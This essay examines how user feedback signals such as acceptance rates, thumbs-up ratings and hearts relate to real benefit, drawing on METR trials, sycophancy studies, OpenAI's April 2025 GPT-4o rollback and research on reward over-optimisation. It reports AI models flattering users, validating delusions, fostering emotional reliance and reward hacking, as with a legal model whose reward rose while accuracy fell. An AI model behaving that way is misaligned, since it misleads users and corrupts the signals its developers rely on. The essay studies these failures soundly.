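If acceptance mostly reflects how helpful a tool feels, its value as a signal depends on how well people can judge whether the tool helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run the main experiments on this question. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a gap of about 40 percentage points from their later estimate.

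The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 and which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

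METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR (2026) still described comparisons of researchers with and without AI as very difficult to run accurately in July 2026.

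A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup over all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had said in advance would go much faster with AI. So people may be able to tell where AI helps more without knowing how much it helps.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build and isn't very important. METR's employees, who presumably know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest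 estimates of value. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both were overstating.

Because some people refuse to work without AI, METR's newest experiment gives it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

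One pilot on one task can't establish how the models compare in general, and it gives no estimate of how much either helps compared with no AI. But the design works well for testing a behavioural signal, because assignment is random and nobody's opinion affects how fast the script runs. A team that also logged acceptances and edits could check whether those measures looked better for the model that helped people more, and repeat the test with other models.

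The coding results are consistent if the acceptance rate mainly measures perception. Ziegler and colleagues link it to how productive programmers feel, and Mozannar and colleagues to how helpful they find a model. METR's first trial shows that such perceptions can be badly wrong. As a rough calculation, if perceived productivity correlates with actual productivity at 0.5, and acceptance is connected to actual productivity only through perceived productivity, the 0.24 correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity implies a correlation with actual productivity of 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. Acceptance would then account for about 1.4% of the variation in actual productivity between programmers.

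### Thumbs-up for conversations that distort judgement

Most chatbot conversations don't produce code that can be tested, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm. It sampled over 500,000 exchanges that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model graded each exchange for its potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values.

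Anthropic gives the example of someone going through a rough patch who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude could distort their beliefs by confirming the suspicion without question, or their values by telling them to put self-protection ahead of communication. It could also write a confrontational message that they send unchanged and later regret.

Users gave more thumbs-up than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions. The pattern held in every subject area, so generous ratings of conversations about relationships aren't the only explanation.

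Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings fell below the baseline where users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgements or done something that didn't fit their values, but stayed above it where users had adopted false beliefs. The drop is less informative than it looks, because one of the main signs of harm was that the user expressed regret, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are less likely to press thumbs up. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly didn't express regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

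The data are observational, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so we can't tell which reply prompted a thumbs-up. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone in distress might rate any sympathetic listener highly, including one who questioned their version of events. The users chose to give a rating, and Anthropic expects them to over-represent people with very good or very bad experiences. The AI's grading also involves subjective judgements, although the researchers checked it against human labels.

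These conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe risk, in about one in 1,300. A thumbs-up could therefore be a reasonable sign of quality in most conversations but misleading in the ones that do the most damage. A team that checked only the overall correlation between ratings and benefit would miss this.

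Sharma and colleagues found a milder result for a preference model, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement barely rose or fell as the groups grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such answers, because picking from a larger group optimises harder for the model's score.

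The preference model didn't show the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. The result suggests that when companies train on approval, what they do with the ratings makes a difference.

### People like chatbots that agree with them

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in the Claude data because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an agreeable chatbot. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published the largest of the experiments discussed here in *Science* in March 2026. To measure how agreeable existing chatbots are, they first took about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where most commenters said the poster had. According to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee,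 2026), a Korean-language article on the study, 11 AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. Lee reports that, on one exploratory measure, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault after talking to the sycophantic AI, compared with 75% otherwise. The radio station KUNC (2026) gives a smaller figure for a broader measure, with participants 10% less willing to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour.

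A product team would have seen only that users wanted to return, and would have counted that as a success. Whether the users were worse off depends on the quarrel. Being less willing to apologise hurts someone who owes an apology but may help someone who apologises too readily. The Reddit cases make it likely that sycophantic chatbots reassure many people who are in the wrong. To show that those people end up worse off, researchers would have to find out what happened to their friendships or marriages.

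*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its normal settings.

People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot was similar to the affirming one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how hard they thought.

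This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. The experiment measured learning by what participants felt they had learned, and METR's developers showed that such impressions can be wrong. Reply length is a measure of behaviour, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves. The experiment does show that one chatbot can draw longer messages from users while another leaves them more willing to return, though a team might treat either result as a sign of a good conversation.

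### Whether users would stand by their preference

A serious objection to treating all this as a failure of the signals is that people who reward an agreeable chatbot may know what they want. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort rather than a debate about how they handled the funeral. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to hand the job over. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose relationships in which somebody else decides. If that is happening here, the thumbs-up is accurate, and a company that overrides it is imposing its own idea of what is good for people.

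One way to help decide between this reading and the view that users are responding to a momentary pull is to see what they choose when they know the consequences. A company could tell users that people who talk to the agreeable version become less willing to apologise, then let them pick a version for the coming month. If most still picked the agreeable one, it would be hard to argue that they were being misled. If they picked the challenging version but gave more thumbs-up to agreement in the moment, those ratings would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

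It would also help to separate warmth from agreement. A chatbot that takes your side usually sounds kind, so a user who rewards it may only be rewarding the kindness. *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments with 1,035 American adults that come close to testing this. Participants discussed their deeply held political positions with chatbots that challenged them. One chatbot was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third also asked questions and paraphrased what the participant had said. People who talked to the third came away with less extreme views and more intellectual humility, so people can be receptive to a chatbot that disagrees with them. But none of the chatbots agreed with the participants, so the experiments can't show whether people would like a warm critic as much as a warm supporter. Testing that would take four versions of a chatbot, combining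 a warm or cool manner with agreement or disagreement. If users rated the two warm versions equally, a company could give users the warmth they want without flattering them.

A third approach is to ask users again later. A month after sending the confrontational message, a user would know how their partner had taken it and could say whether they would want the same help again. Asking later works less well for false beliefs, because a person who still believes in the conspiracy will probably still be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. In those cases the team has to check whether the belief is true.

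## Using the signals to check tests and releases

A team that has to approve a release this week can't wait a month to ask users how things turned out. GitHub, for example, trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's next edit suggestions alone. Such teams must rely on offline tests and a short trial with users. Behavioural signals can make both more trustworthy, even if they are only loosely linked to any benefit.

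### What a validator is for

A team can use regenerate, edit or acceptance rates to check whether its offline tests predict how users respond to a model. For every model it has tried on users, the team compares the offline score with the change the model caused in, for example, the regenerate rate. If models with higher scores have usually lowered the rate, the tests measure something that users notice. If there is no relationship, the team should find out why before using those tests to choose between new models.

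A team can also use these signals to stop a release. If a new version passes every offline test, but the 1% of users who get it regenerate answers twice as often as users of the current version, the team has good reason to wait until it knows what is wrong. A good result deserves less weight, because users can like answers that don't help them.

These signals can check a test or release only if nobody has trained the model to move them. Suppose users press thumbs up for correct answers and also for compliments. If a team compares several models that compliment users about equally often, the one with the most thumbs-up is probably right most often. If the team then trains a model on thumbs-up, the model may learn to compliment users more, which is easier than being right more often. The next A/B test would show more thumbs-up whether the model had become more accurate or just more complimentary.

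The condition also has to cover closely related signals. A model trained on thumbs ratings will probably also do well when users compare answers side by side, because both depend on the same user preferences. But a fall in a signal is still informative after a model has been trained on it. If a model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings gets fewer, something has gone wrong.

### How Meta tested a prediction of hearts

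Han and colleagues at Meta give a rare public example of using a live signal to test an offline one. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta's chatbot has enough traffic that the researchers could put 100,000 of them into a training set.

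To compare signals, they used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each input. They controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, among other things. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down.

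These are small effects. If 40% of new users normally come back, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to about 42%, and 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Thumbs-down was almost as closely related to retention as hearts were, but in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, so the difference between hearts and thumbs-up could be due to chance. They also chose hearts partly because they liked the encouraging answers that tended to receive them, and they acknowledge that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

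The test of their reward model is more impressive. They took ten chatbot versions that Meta had already A/B tested on users, none directly optimised for hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the reward model estimated how likely each answer was to get a heart. The average estimate for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had caused among users.

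Ten is a small number of models. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(0.95) \approx 1.83, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10-3}} \approx 0.38$$

The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 1.09 to 2.57, which converts to a correlation between about 0.80 and 0.99. Even 0.80 would be useful. But the formula assumes ten independent models, and successive versions of one company's chatbot probably have a lot in common, so the real uncertainty is larger. Meta also redacted the numbers on its chart, so outsiders can't tell whether the versions differed by 2% or 50%.

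A prediction like this can save a lot of live testing. If users heart 0.1% of messages, an A/B test with a million messages in each group has a margin of error of about 9% of the base rate. Reducing the margin to 5% would take about three million messages in each group. A smaller test could easily miss a 10% fall in hearts, which limits the releases a team can block based on a live test.

The reward model predicted the reaction, not any benefit to the user. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. They recommend using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

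Elsewhere in the paper they are less cautious and say they can predict how "an arbitrary new LLM" would affect users, as measured by hearts. The ten versions don't support that claim for a model trained to win hearts, which is what Meta built next. The method may also not work for every signal. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers. This matters because hearts were chosen partly for their link with retention.

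### GitHub's three stages

GitHub tests its code-completion models offline, then with staff, then with users. The offline tests check that the code builds and passes tests. A separate AI model also scores each completion for quality, relevance and helpfulness, because developers may not want a completion even if it runs. Next, GitHub's own developers and some partners use the models side by side and comment on readability, trust and "taste", while specialists in particular programming languages look for problems specific to those languages. Finally, the candidate goes into an A/B test, where GitHub measures acceptance, retained characters and speed, among many other things. It releases the model only if the improvements are statistically significant.

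The staff trial exposed a problem early in the development of next edit suggestions. GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. When staff tried the model, it tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests contain the final changes but not the half-finished steps on the way to them. An acceptance rate might have missed this problem, because it can be higher for a model that makes fewer suggestions.

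The nearly thirty models that GitHub turned down in the summer of 2025 were candidates to replace its May model, which stayed in use until November. Acceptance rate was a reasonable check on them because GitHub hadn't used it as a training reward. But GitHub doesn't say how many failed at each stage, so we can't tell how often its offline tests approved a model that users then rejected.

Testing so many candidates creates a risk of its own. Suppose thirty candidates are all exactly as good as the current model, and each gets an A/B test with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them "wins" is

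$$1 - 0.975^{30} \approx 53\%$$

A candidate can win a test by luck. The remedy is to test the winner again on users who weren't in the first test, because a lucky winner has only a 2.5% chance of winning again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A *New York Times* investigation reported the emails, and it ran in Malaysia's The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). At the time, OpenAI's engineers were working on an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

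The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training.

The engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Khaleej Times, which carried the same investigation, says a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, had also generally looked good.

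The testers on OpenAI's staff were less happy, but accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI says some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The difference matters because vague unease is much easier to overrule than a named fault. In both accounts, though, people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour gave OpenAI a warning, and it launched the update anyway because users had liked it.

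The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

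The A/B test didn't catch the sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to please users would do well on all three. No other release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI also believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

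Keeping the ratings out of training might not have been enough. A signal that isn't used in training is harder to exploit, but it still can't detect a fault that users enjoy. People tend to like agreeable chatbots, so if HH had become sycophantic for some other reason, the A/B test might well have favoured it anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that memory could also make sycophancy worse in some cases. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI would need to compare the update with a version trained without the ratings to separate these causes, but its published account includes no such comparison.

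The March emails suggest another weakness of the A/B test, which only compares a candidate with the model in use. If GPT-4o was already too flattering in March, a candidate could match it on every measure and still be bad for some users.

OpenAI promised to change its process in several ways:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
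- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by staff.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is probably the most valuable, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It would be stronger if OpenAI had said who could block a launch and how sure they had to be. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help with people who enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, but it would do little for someone who stays grateful for bad advice. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop rewarding models for thumbs-up, or to keep any signal out of training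 so that it can serve as a check.

### What OpenAI has measured since

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former tester asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test is much more useful if the team knows how its scores relate to what happens in real conversations, and OpenAI has since published some evidence on this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both offline and live results for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI randomly sampled answers and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline test was therefore a fairly good guide to the live improvement.

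But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. As with thumbs-up, if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, a model that had learned to flatter people in ways the grader missed would score as well as one that had stopped flattering them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used different graders. The improvement is probably real, since a grader that checks answers for flattery measures the problem much more directly than a thumbs-up does, but a new set of human judges would be a better check.

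OpenAI has also tried using people's reactions to find faults it hadn't thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the code deleted entire rows without a backup. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became obvious only when the user complained.

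Sheahan says that OpenAI doesn't treat sentiment as a goal or a training target. Sentiment is therefore a validator in the sense used here, and a well-designed one, because a fall in mood starts an investigation but doesn't settle it. However, it only catches problems that make users unhappy. A person whom ChatGPT has flattered into quitting their job may sound delighted throughout the conversation, so a search that begins with worsening moods would probably miss many of the cases that caused trouble in April 2025.

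An offline evaluation can also be checked without users' reactions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They used an AI grader to measure how often the answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and treated those rates as forecasts. After the release, they ran the same grader on live conversations to check the forecasts. This tests an offline evaluation more directly than comparing it with thumbs or hearts, because it counts the same faults before and after release.

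The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases for which OpenAI also had results from its usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

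One of the worst forecasts was for "emotional reliance", a problem similar to the trouble with GPT-4o. The category covers answers that encourage harmful dependency on the chatbot. The rate for the previous model was 12.6 per 100,000 answers. The researchers forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 32.1. (This case isn't among the 13, which cover only categories with a matching set of difficult prompts.) The error may be partly because the simulation replaces a single answer in a conversation conducted by another model, whereas dependency can build up over many exchanges. But Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, and they attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

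OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company has already used the method to inform release decisions. It warns that the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so targeted tests are still necessary. OpenAI has such tests for emotional reliance and delusions, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that they use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use. The simulation's 20 categories don't include sycophancy, so it provides no figures to compare with the live ones for GPT-5.

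### Why more searches were bad news for Bing

All these checks assume that the team knows whether a rise in a signal is good or bad. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Two of Bing's main measures of progress, its share of searches and its revenue, improved significantly. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%.

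The likely explanation is that people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were useless. Splitting the number of queries into two parts makes the problem easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}$$

Suppose people normally make 2 queries per session and have 10 sessions a month, for a total of 20 queries. With the bug, they make 2.3 queries per session but have only 9.6 sessions. The total rises 10%, to about 22 queries, even though each search takes more work and people are beginning to leave. A good search engine should lower queries per session and raise sessions per month.

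To avoid this mistake, a product team can write down before an A/B test why a better model would move a signal in a particular direction, then ask whether a worse model could move it the same way. Longer conversations might mean that people are getting more help or that they have to keep correcting the chatbot. A lower regenerate rate might mean better first answers, or that users have given up on getting a good one. If both explanations are plausible, the team needs a second measure to distinguish them.

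Bing's second measure was how often people came back. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, because a company could raise revenue by filling its site with advertisements. Counting return visits makes sense for a search engine, which people mostly visit to find something else. It wouldn't have alerted OpenAI to the problem with HH, because HH also brought people back more often. People may return to a chatbot for the chatbot itself, so a return visit is weaker evidence that the last one helped.

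### When the evidence disagrees

If a fall in user signals can block a release, it will sometimes block an improvement. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but when Sheahan had AI models look for faults in real conversations, they found more problems with GPT-5's conversational tone, which matched public complaints that it was less warm. If OpenAI had let any fall in approval stop a release, it might have kept the more flattering model. A fall should therefore stop a release only until the team can explain it, and the team should use that explanation to decide what to do next.

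The table below lists the six ways user signals, offline tests and expert testers can disagree. It assumes nobody has trained the candidate to raise the user signals. If somebody has, a good result in the first column is very weak evidence, and a bad one is a serious warning.

| User signals | Offline tests | Experts | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Worried | Users enjoy a fault that no test covers, as with GPT-4o | Hold the release, and build a test for the experts' concern |
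| Good | Bad | Satisfied | The tests are out of date, or they catch errors that users and experts overlook | Read the failed cases; release only if the tests are wrong |
| Good | Bad | Worried | The model is worse in a way that raises the signal, as with Bing's bug | Reject the candidate, and reconsider which direction of the signal is good |
| Bad | Good | Satisfied | Slow answers or a changed interface, a real fault, or less flattery | Repeat the test with equal speed and the same interface; release only if the remaining fall has a harmless cause |
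| Bad | Good | Worried | The offline tests miss something that people notice | Reject the candidate, and add the cases that users disliked to the tests |
| Bad | Bad | Satisfied | The experts tried different tasks from ordinary users | Reject the candidate, and give the experts a sample of real requests |

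## How optimising a signal breaks it

When a team optimises a signal, by training on it or just by keeping the models that score well, its link to answer quality can fail in several ways. Some failures only make a result look better than it is, while others make the answers worse.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

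Regressional failure comes from measurement error, because selecting for a signal always selects for favourable errors too. If a team tests ten models and keeps the one with the lowest regenerate rate, that model is probably better than average, but its rate was probably also lowered by luck.

In an extremal failure, optimisation pushes the signal outside the range anyone has observed. Suppose users edited between 20% and 40% of the emails written by a company's past models, and the models with fewer edits wrote better. A new model with an edit rate of 2% may write excellent emails, or it may write bland two-sentence emails that contain nothing to correct. The company can't tell which from the old data. The relationship between edit rate and quality may always have been curved and only looked straight between 20% and 40%, or it may change at very low rates.

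A causal failure happens when a team changes the signal in a way that doesn't affect quality. People who like an answer rarely regenerate it, but removing the regenerate button lowers the regenerate rate without making anyone like the answers more. The mistake can be harder to spot. People with simple requests tend to make few edits and be happy with what they get. If a team steers users towards simple requests, edits will fall, but the product will be no better at hard ones.

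Adversarial failure requires someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If an employer rewards programmers for accepting AI suggestions, they may likewise accept everything and delete most of it. Even without a reward, a user who knows that the company trains on regenerate clicks can regenerate every refusal in the hope of getting fewer refusals.

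The categories overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one, because Goodhart described relationships that collapse under pressure, whereas a signal with only regressional error still points in the right direction. The regressional kind is worth listing separately mainly because a team can correct for it.

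### How much of a good result is luck

Let $s = v + e$ be the signal, where $v$ is the part that reflects better answers and $e$ is the error. Assume $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want the expected value of $v$ for a model with a given $s$.

Take the quantity $v - ks$ and choose $k$ so that it is uncorrelated with $s$:

$$\operatorname{cov}(v - ks,\, s) = \operatorname{var}(v) - k\,[\operatorname{var}(v) + \operatorname{var}(e)] = 0$$

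Because everything here is normal, uncorrelated also means independent. Knowing $s$ then tells us nothing about $v - ks$, whose average is zero, so the expected value of $v$ must be $ks$:

$$E[v \mid s] = s \times \frac{\operatorname{var}(v)}{\operatorname{var}(v) + \operatorname{var}(e)}$$

Suppose a team tests ten candidate models. For each one, let $s$ be how many percentage points its regenerate rate is below the candidates' average. Real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and errors from chance, server speed and so on have a standard deviation of 0.8. The variances are 0.36 and 0.64, so $k$ is 0.36 and the signal has a standard deviation of 1.

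The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning model will appear to lower the regenerate rate by 1.54 points. We should expect only 0.55 of those points (0.36 × 1.54) to come from better answers. A team that could measure quality directly would pick a model whose better answers lower the rate by an average of 0.92 points.

| Candidates tested | Winner's apparent advantage | Expected real advantage | Overstatement |
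|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 points | 0.55 points | 0.99 points |
| 30 | 2.04 points | 0.74 points | 1.31 points |

Testing more candidates still helps, but the overstatement grows faster than the real advantage. The team should keep the winner but expect a smaller advantage than it measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since the team only has to apply Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying the measured advantage by 0.36. The team needs to know how large the errors are to make this correction. It can estimate the part due to chance by testing a model against an identical copy, but that won't reveal an advantage that comes from faster servers.

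The formula also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If one candidate appears to beat the average by nine points, the formula treats 3.2 of those points as real, but the most likely explanation is that the regenerate button failed to load for some users. When rare, huge errors like this give the distribution a long tail, the largest apparent gains are mostly error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure too hard is useless or harmful.

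### When quality peaks and then falls

When a model is trained against a reward, the reward and the quality of its answers often both rise at first, but later the reward keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It departs from the normal assumptions, under which a higher signal always means higher expected quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured the curves carefully. Measuring true quality would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one.

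They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured the distance from the original model as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true score followed these formulas:

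$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-n formula, picking the best of 6 answers gives a distance of about 1 and a true gain of 0.75. Picking the best of 148 gives a distance of 2 and the maximum gain, 1. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a distance of 3, and the gain falls back to 0.75.

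One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the large model scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the large model scored even higher than the sponge. Results on individual questions are therefore erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

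Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss described by $\beta$ mostly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Regressional error alone would never make the curve turn down, so it can't be the whole explanation.

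The experiment measured how badly a small model imitates a large one, and treated the large one's output as the truth. It left out the gap between what real users approve of and what helps them, which matters a great deal for products. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Later work has shown that the curve doesn't always have this shape. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n sampling to an auction in which the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a signal can be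 wrong without doing harm. If a logging bug adds one point to every model's regenerate rate, the models still rank in the right order.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes what looks more like a steady fall in accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45 of a legal reasoning model's 476 training steps, the reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. That test had only 84 questions, but on a larger set of 320, the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. Its answers were also 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

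Methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way when optimised far enough, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

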